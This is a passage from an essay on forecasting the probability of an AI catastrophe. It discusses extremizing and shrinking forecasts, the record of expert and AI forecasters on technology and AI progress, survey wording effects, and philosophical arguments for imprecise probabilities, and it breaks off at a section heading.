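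Analysts correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled forecast away from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a:

log(p̂/(1−p̂)) = a × (average of the forecasters' log-odds),

where p̂ is the corrected probability. This raises the pooled odds to the power a. With a = 2, the pooled 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or 94%. A pooled 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 81, or 1.2%.

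Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and others that entered a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, found that pooled probabilities matched events better after being pushed closer to 0 or 1. One reason is that each forecaster knows they lack part of the evidence and hedges. The other is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Someone who should say 98% can be at most two points too high but many points too low, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, toward the middle.

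In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a version of the formula on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. It did better than several common pooling methods. The questions were similar to one another, and the forecasters learned the answers to all of them, so the researchers could check which factor worked.

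The formula implicitly assumes that everyone started from 50%, which matters for catastrophes. Suppose two forecasters start from a 1% probability of catastrophe, and each finds separate evidence that raises it to 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so together they multiply the odds by 121, and someone with both should estimate 55%. The standard formula with a = 2 would instead lower the pooled 10% to 1.2%, even though both forecasters had found reasons for alarm.

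Extremizing should therefore move a forecast away from the forecasters' shared starting point, which for a rare disaster can mean raising the forecast. Garfinkel observed that people in the AI debate start from very different probabilities. Until they agree on a starting point, a pooled forecast of 10% could be too high or too low.

### The record of AI forecasters

Computers can now produce as many forecasts as anyone wants, which makes pooling them much easier. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a regular comparison in which professional forecasters still clearly outscored bots as recently as the second quarter of 2025.

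People still argue about how to measure forecasting skill. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, compared the two on its own benchmark. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison matched improving AI systems against forecasts that superforecasters had made in 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market prices they had been given.

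For catastrophic risk, the kind of question matters more than whether human or AI forecasters are ahead overall. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election, and that experts think they still trail the best superforecasters on them. Many questions about AI risk are conditional. Human and AI forecasters have also kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year, and it did. Since the expert panel links rapid progress with a fivefold increase in risk, underestimating progress could make estimates of the risk too low.

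AI forecasters may also be biased in the other direction. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge toward 50%. For example, a model might give 60% when the right answer was 85%, or stay at or below 95% on a settled question to allow for something unexpected. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, turns a forecast of 30% into 19% and one of 70% into 81%. This improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A correction of almost the same size also worked best for the superforecasters' answers. The correction helps only if the original forecast is on the right side of 50%, because it makes mistaken forecasts more confident too.

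A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, on 1,587 questions. The Brier score worsened by 1.7%. Moving forecasts toward the average for a group of related questions improved the score by 0.9% or 1.6%, depending on the method, but doing this on the log-odds scale worsened it by 2.3%. The effects are small, and the two papers tested different systems on different questions, so they don't show why the correction helped in one case and not in the other.

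The √3 correction would lower the AI models' forecast of catastrophe by 2050 from 6% to 0.8%. If the models hedge toward 50%, their forecast is too high, and the expert panel's 2% may be too high as well. If they behave like the newer system in Yuan and colleagues' test, the correction would introduce an error. Nobody can tell which is true from the models' past forecasts of global catastrophes, because no such catastrophe has occurred.

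### When to shrink an estimate instead

A single noisy estimate usually needs the opposite treatment. Shrinking an estimate means moving it toward a prior, the probability that a person would give without it. If both the prior and the errors in the estimate follow bell curves on the log-odds scale, the corrected figure is a weighted average:

corrected log-odds = w × (estimate) + (1−w) × (prior), with w = s²/(s² + e²).

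The estimate and the prior are both in log-odds. In the formula, s is the standard deviation of the true values around the prior, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. A larger e gives the estimate less weight.

Suppose a typical new technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an analyst estimates 50% for one technology. If the real differences between technologies (s) and the errors in the estimates (e) are equally large, the corrected figure is 9%. If e is twice s, it is 2.5%. With s and e equal, an estimate of 0.01% would rise to about 0.1%. Shrinking moves both estimates toward the 1% prior, which takes the 50% estimate far from 50%.

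Shrinking an estimate matters more when it was selected for being extreme. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value will usually be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is probably inflated by chance error. The same problem affects a reader who hears only the most alarming estimate. In the earlier example with 20 forecasters and evidence for 10%, that reader would typically hear 42%, while a company that quoted only the most reassuring forecaster would report 1.7%. Both figures need to move toward 10%.

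Analysts may need both extremizing and shrinking because the two address different problems. They extremize a pooled forecast because its members have different evidence, and they shrink an individual estimate because it contains error. To decide how much to adjust in either case, they need many similar forecasts with known outcomes. With a pooled forecast of 10% on each of 100 such questions, about ten events would happen if the forecast was right, and about one if the correct figure was 1.2%. No such set of questions exists for extinction and other unprecedented catastrophes. Shrinking also requires a value for s, which means knowing how much the true risk varies from one technology to another.

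AI forecasters probably share more of their evidence than people predicting elections and wars do, so a factor borrowed from geopolitical forecasting probably doesn't suit them. The participants in the 2023 project had read each other's arguments for eight weeks and could repeat them accurately, so they had little private evidence left to combine. For a group like that, a factor close to 1, which leaves the pooled estimate almost unchanged, is easier to defend than a factor of 2.

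## How experts have erred about new technologies

Forecasters have no record of past extinctions to check an estimate against, but they do have thousands of old forecasts about what new technologies would do and when. These can help correct a new estimate if most of their errors went in the same direction. If forecasters usually expected a technology to arrive later than it did, new forecasts of that kind should be moved earlier, whether or not this brings a probability closer to 50%.

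### Famous mistakes

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A reactor was running in Chicago by the end of 1942. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

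Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don’t Worry – It Can’t Happen* describes an article that *Scientific American* published seven years after Rutherford's speech to reassure readers about chain reactions. French physicists had started a reaction in a mass of uranium under water and watched it die out, because most of the neutrons moved too fast to split more atoms. According to the article, most scientists expected chain reactions in general to die out. Engineers later built reactors by slowing the neutrons down, and bombs by using material that fast neutrons can split. Sandberg argues that an experiment under one set of conditions is poor evidence of safety when people can change the conditions. He thinks people make the same mistake when they argue that AI will stay safe because existing systems are too unreliable to do much harm.

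These experts all expected too little, but experts who expected too much are just as easy to find. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected electricity to become "too cheap to meter". In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of such lists, either of prescient forecasts or of embarrassing ones. Neither kind of list gives a hit rate. If experts made 10,000 forecasts and 95% came true, the 500 failures would still be enough to fill a book, and nobody would bother to reprint the successes. People remember Rutherford's error, but the many physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines are not famous for it.

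### Hit rates

An article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks retells the story that in 1943 the president of IBM predicted a world market for perhaps five computers, but argues that forecasters of military technology have done much better than such stories suggest. The main evidence comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), in which ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was an adventure novel. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for predictions about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for predictions about weapons, armour and vehicles.

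Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found much lower success rates. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38% to 39% of the forecasts they examined for up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of those for eleven years or more. The project was also larger, starting with 310 checkable forecasts and later extended to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

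The two results differ so much partly because the studies define success differently. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 succeeded if the event came between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had appeared. A forecaster who predicted that a technology would arrive twenty years later than it did would fail the first test but get full marks on the second. The 0.87 for information technology is therefore compatible with forecasters habitually underestimating how fast it improves.

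Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". Some of the 81 statements contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on land or air platforms, so one of them was bound to be right. The most serious gap, as they acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that no one on their list had predicted, which are the kind most likely to catch a society unprepared. If forecasters name ten inventions and eight appear, they score 80%, but if twenty important inventions appeared in all, they foresaw only 40% of them.

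Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. Other collections of forecasts lean toward overconfidence. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, which Albright attributed to steady trends in cost and performance already visible in 1967. Popular futurists can do far worse. The programmer Dan Luu scored several and put the accuracy of the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%.

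Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from studies like these. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated at 50% or badly overconfident at 95%. Questions also vary in difficulty, and he was not convinced by Fye and colleagues' comparisons with random guessing. A hit rate from one collection is therefore a poor guide to another, and we can learn almost nothing from a hit rate of 76% or 14% about whether someone's 10% chance of catastrophe should be higher or lower.

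### Which way the errors went

To see how experts have erred about new technologies, we need forecasts of something that was later measured, such as energy costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from simple models. One model, Wright's law, assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and another that they fall by a fixed percentage each year.

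CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* found that costs for five of the six technologies had fallen further than the middle forecasts of both the experts and the models. The models' forecasts were closer, and their ranges included the actual cost much more often. The researchers warned against generalizing from so few technologies, whose costs tend to move together because the same climate policies affect them. *Clean technology cost projections*, a later data set for energy planners, notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

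Military planners have erred in the other direction. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes a long American record of expecting too much too soon. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of a missile defence system called Nike-X. The United States eventually opened only one site and closed it within months, because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, and cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out and ships could not supply enough power. Lin finds a pattern often called Amara's law, in which people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He chose his examples to illustrate optimism, so they do not show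 how common it is.

Public predictions about AI also used to be too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the most popular answer was 15 to 25 years ahead. Someone who gave that answer every decade would be wrong each time until AI really was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet mistake, which Armstrong and Sotala accepted. People still use the finding to dismiss expert opinion on AI.

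People who volunteer a prediction may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1970s survey of computer scientists, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. The bold predictions of that period were therefore not typical of the field.

### The AI record since 2022

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, and the answers to 38 were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to results AI systems later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

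| Result that AI reached | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four results, by a factor nearer to four than to 65. The factor of 65 assumes the results were independent, in which case the superforecasters' numbers imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500. But the results share a cause, since language models improved at almost everything faster than people expected. That makes them closer to one big surprise than to four, and the superforecasters could have given the whole set a chance of up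 to 2.3% without contradicting themselves.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A general tendency to underestimate technology would not explain both kinds of error.

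Across the 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, which such rules tend to predict well. Pooling the participants' forecasts made them considerably more accurate. Their median forecast did not beat the trend rule, but there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

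In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored a later set of forecasts covering about 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. They included his own, several of which he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
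| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both tests, Todd had expected more than most of the panel did. The panel also forecast a measure by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR times how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By May 8, before the survey had closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters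 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The largest miss was in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a December 2024 survey by the research project AI Impacts of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found its experts more hopeful, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called it "pure fantasy" when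 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted such results in July 2025.

The researchers whose median date was 2054 had not ruled out 2026, though that median looks absurd now. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance over thirty years, with the same chance every year, gives it about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. On the same assumption, a 60% chance by 2040 implies about a 7% chance by September 2026. Events that unlikely do happen, so a single miss is weaker evidence of bias than the fact that so many forecasts missed in the same direction.

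Some forecasts expected progress too soon. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that listeners should have expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. Events have also moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. But the scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

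Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider economy have been about right so far. Most forecasters did not expect large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none. So people who badly underestimated what AI could do still judged its short-run effects on society correctly. Large effects may still come later.

Todd's selection probably makes the general error look larger than it is. People write new tests just beyond what AI can do, and developers then work to raise scores on them, so scores are often about to rise quickly on the tests that people still forecast. The revenue figures do not have this problem, and they show a smaller error in the same direction.

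### Why forecasts go wrong

Experts most often err by giving ranges that are too narrow. If an expert's central estimate is right but their 90% range is half as wide as it should be, the range will contain the truth only about 59% of the time. In the energy study, the experts' ranges were both too narrow and off centre. When a range is too narrow, the usual advice to move extreme probabilities toward the middle is sound, because widening the range brings the probability of crossing a distant threshold closer to 50%.

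Other errors bias a forecast in one direction. Todd says he did not fully appreciate how steady progress looks on a test. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 4% in the first half-year, which seems like almost no progress. A person who extends that two-point gain in a straight line expects 12% after two and a half years, but the score will be 64%. This error makes the forecast too low while the doubling lasts. It reverses when growth reaches a limit, as happened when ships could not supply enough power for the rail gun.

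He also gave too much weight to an old trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. After a year, it has grown by a factor of 3.3 on the old trend and 8 on the new one. A forecast between the two would be too low if the new trend continued and too high if progress returned to its old pace. Forecasting between them was reasonable when the speed-up might have been temporary, and one speed-up that lasted does not show that forecasters should always trust the latest trend.

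Incentives can make forecasts too cautious or too bold. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much in that time. A timid forecast that turns out wrong does an academic less harm than a bold one. Lin finds that military programme managers, by contrast, compete for money and get it by promising a lot. The heads of AI companies, the group whose forecasts Todd found too fast, raise capital on those forecasts. A reader who knows what a forecaster stands to gain can often guess the direction of the error, though not its size.

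Experts do better when the question suits what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which engineers rate how complex a design is and how much each unit has to be adapted to its site. Analysts then use the record of similar designs to estimate how fast costs will fall. In tests on wind and solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Asking the engineers directly for future costs had worked badly. For AI, the equivalent would be to ask specialists what a system can do and where it fails, and to use trends to forecast the date.

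### Answers that depend on the wording

Some apparent errors in experts' forecasts about technology come from how the survey question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

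An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. The 69 years between the survey's dates for the two, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, therefore do not measure anything about AI. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, which may have reminded them of difficulties they would not think of when asked about "every task". The dates had also moved since the previous year's survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. A critic can use the same survey to argue that AI researchers expect slow progress or fast progress, depending on which date they quote.

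The surveys also vary the form of the answer. They ask some people for the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others for its probability by fixed years, such as ten or twenty years from now. Fixed years tend to produce later forecasts. A researcher might name 2045 as the year with a 50% chance, yet give only 30% when asked about 2045. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The single date in a headline therefore depends on those choices as well as on the researchers' views.

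Wording also affects answers about catastrophe, though less strongly. Depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Averaging the answers to several wordings is safer than relying on any one of them, but the average is not necessarily closer to 50%.

### Correcting in the right direction

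Suppose forecasters' log-odds on questions of the form "will AI do this by that date?" have been too low by about 1. The natural correction is to add 1 to the log-odds of the next forecast. The table compares this correction with moderation, again using the crude rule of halving the log-odds.

| Stated chance that AI does something by a certain date | After adding 1 to the log-odds | After halving the log-odds |
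|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 19% |
| 40% | 64% | 45% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |

Raising probabilities to correct for having underestimated the speed of AI progress is different from moving them toward 50% to correct for overconfidence. Both corrections raise a 5% forecast, which may be why people confuse them. But a forecaster who has been too slow about AI and responds by becoming less sure lowers an 80% forecast, which makes the old error worse. The 40% forecast should rise above 50%, but moderation can take it no further than 50%.

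Such a correction works only while the bias lasts. Todd reports that he had dealt with both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. Wind power experts also adjusted, lowering their cost forecasts after five years of falling costs. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* gives their revised view of the period to 2050. Adding the old correction to the new forecasts would correct for the same bias twice.

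Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the AI panel also revised its forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The average rose by 0.20 for experts and by 0.39 for superforecasters, who had started lower. The revision seems to have been too small, since METR's measure nearly reached the panel's new forecast within weeks. A group that keeps revising in the same direction should consider whether to make the next revision now.

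People who forecast the speed of AI well may not be good at judging its danger. In the most direct test, the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. A positive correlation might have been a reason to put more trust in the higher estimates. But most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the result reflects general forecasting skill. It is weak evidence on whether the experts' lead on the four AI results should count in favour of their higher estimates of extinction.

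Skill at long-range forecasting also varies by subject. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Knowing a technology well may likewise help people forecast the technology but not what governments do about it.

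With nuclear weapons, experts made opposite errors about the technology and the disaster it might cause. Rutherford thought useful atomic energy was impossible nine years before the first reactor. In 1960 the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. It did continue, but none went off in war. This is another hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often catastrophe forecasts fail, but it does refute the inference that people who underestimate a technology must also underestimate the disaster that may follow.

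Evidence of faster progress can still justify a higher estimate of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who accepts both figures should raise their overall estimate if the record persuades them that progress will be rapid, but even certainty about that would raise it only to 10%. A history of AI beating benchmarks does not justify going higher. That would require a reason to think 10% is too low for a world of rapid progress, such as evidence that failure is the default there.

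## Whether to give a single number at all

Some people think nobody should give an estimate for a catastrophe without precedent, which would leave no estimate to correct for past errors. Gold would warn the public about AI without giving a figure. Some philosophers would give a range and decline to pick any number inside it. The difficulty of checking an extreme forecast supports both views.

### How many cases it takes

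Suppose someone gives a very low probability to each of n independent events, and none of them happens. If each event had probability p, the chance of seeing none was (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, a 95% upper bound on the true rate. Supporting a claim of 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an event, and supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The 2022 tournament's 38 answered questions could not have supported a figure below about 8%, even if every one had concerned an unlikely event that did not happen.

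A forecaster's overall score is even weaker evidence of how well they judge small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Each would need to make about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, each would need to make about 100 million.

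So many questions are needed mainly because the two forecasters answer different ones, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those concern events with a true chance below 1%, where the two forecasts differ. Nobody has anywhere near 1,000 questions that resemble an AI catastrophe.

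Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score pushes estimates up. It gives an infinite penalty to someone who says zero and is wrong, but barely penalizes someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates does best by reporting a figure near the high end, which they describe in a footnote as the average of the range rather than the median. But the average is the right figure for a bet, so the score rewards the correct answer here.

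### The critics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. For asteroid impacts, scientists have the first two. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and they use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has comparable cases or theory for AI, and the testing problem rules out a track record, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates for AI "feelings dressed up as numbers".

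They object to using such estimates in public policy, but not in academic work or private decisions. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine, and that a probability alone isn't a reason. The essay still has influence, and Shendruk quoted it in September 2026 when she criticized Hubinger's 10%.

The essay also asserts that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader pointed out, uncertainty applies to this claim too. There are no more past cases to support a forecast that restrictions would do harm than a forecast that AI will. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but set aside the reasons why they might underestimate it, because they think the people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Like Cowen's similar argument,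 this appeal to the burden of proof doesn't support a low probability.

Harford's criticism, from October 2026, would apply even to an accurate number. He retells the story of planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but given little thought to whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been perfect and still useless to the company. Two officials could likewise agree on a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe but need different laws, because one fears a virus that terrorists design with AI and the other fears a system that nobody can switch off.

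He doubts that swapping estimates of doom is a good way to start a conversation about regulation, since people also make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. He is more hopeful about forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because we can observe such disasters and may learn something from them about larger ones.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* proposes judging whether a probability is useful by whether evidence could correct it. In 1662 John Graunt used London's parish records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown the mistake. Nothing that happens can show that a 30% chance of doom was wrong. The essay recommends testing narrower claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models deceptive.

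The usual argument for giving a number is that people have to act, and every action implies something about probability. *Not Even Wrong* answers that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without agreeing on the probability of the next pandemic. But suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a programme that would cut the damage from a $1 trillion pandemic by a tenth. The programme would save $100 billion if the pandemic came, so it pays for itself only if the chance of the pandemic is at least 1%. Ministers deciding purely on money act as if the chance is at least 1% when they approve the programme and lower when they refuse, even if nobody mentions a number.

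This reply shows less than people sometimes claim, because approving the programme implies only that a person's probability is above 1%. It could be 2% or 90%. A person's decisions may therefore be consistent with a range of probabilities, and some philosophers think a rational person's beliefs can be just as indefinite.

### Belief as a range

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley hold that a person with certain kinds of evidence should not have an exact probability. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) opposes this view but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to exploit, so a 54% chance that the next object is toothpaste seems no better supported than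 18% or 91%. On Levi, Joyce and Walley's view, a range such as 10% to 80% fits the evidence better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the standard version of this theory, in which a person's belief is a set of probability functions. The set works like a committee whose members each give an exact probability to every statement, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities for a catastrophe range from 1% to 50%, the person believes only that the chance is somewhere in that range.

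This differs from being unsure which probability is correct. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 91% can average the two and say 46%. The committee's members have no weights, so they can't take an average. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends such beliefs and describes their distinguishing feature as suspension of judgment. If a critic asks why the members don't assign weights, the defender answers that the weights would be as arbitrary as the single number they were meant to replace.

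We can tell this attitude apart from a 50% credence by adding a dollar to an offer. Someone at exactly 50% is indifferent between $50 and a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste. If the cash goes up to $51, they will take it. For someone whose range is 10% to 80%, the ticket is worth between $10 and $80, so the extra dollar doesn't settle which option is better.

Many people make choices that fit a range of probabilities better than a single one. In an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities produces both preferences, but people with a range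 can have both if they dislike bets whose chances they don't know. A simpler explanation is that they suspect whoever filled the urn of trying to cheat them.

A very wide range of probabilities can still respond to evidence. A person updates the range by applying Bayes' theorem to each probability in it. Suppose their range for an AI catastrophe runs from 0.1% to 90%, and they learn something that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe will happen as if it will not. Odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999, and odds of 9 to 1 become 90 to 1, so the new range runs from about 1% to about 99%. After three more pieces of evidence of the same strength, it runs from about 91% to about 99.999%.

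If the starting range of probabilities runs from 0 to 1, evidence never narrows it. A probability that starts at zero stays there, because evidence multiplies the odds and zero times any number is zero. Every other probability in the range can still be reached from some starting point, however much evidence arrives. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a harmless result of modelling complete ignorance and recommended starting from a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1. Belief inertia is awkward for anyone who says the risk from AI could be anything at all. If they mean it literally, no experiment or near-disaster could change their mind, so they have no use for the better evidence that critics ask for.

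New information can also make a range wider. Suppose someone has no idea whether a statement is true, so their range for it is 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin, writes whichever is true, the statement or its denial, on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and then paints over the markings that show which side is heads. Before the toss, the chance of heads is exactly 50%. If the coin lands with the statement facing up, it has landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so the person's range for heads also becomes 0 to 1. The same happens if the denial lands facing up. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the theory is defective. A defender can answer that once the person knows that "heads" and "the statement is true" are either both true or both false, they should be equally unsure of both.

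### Elga's two bets

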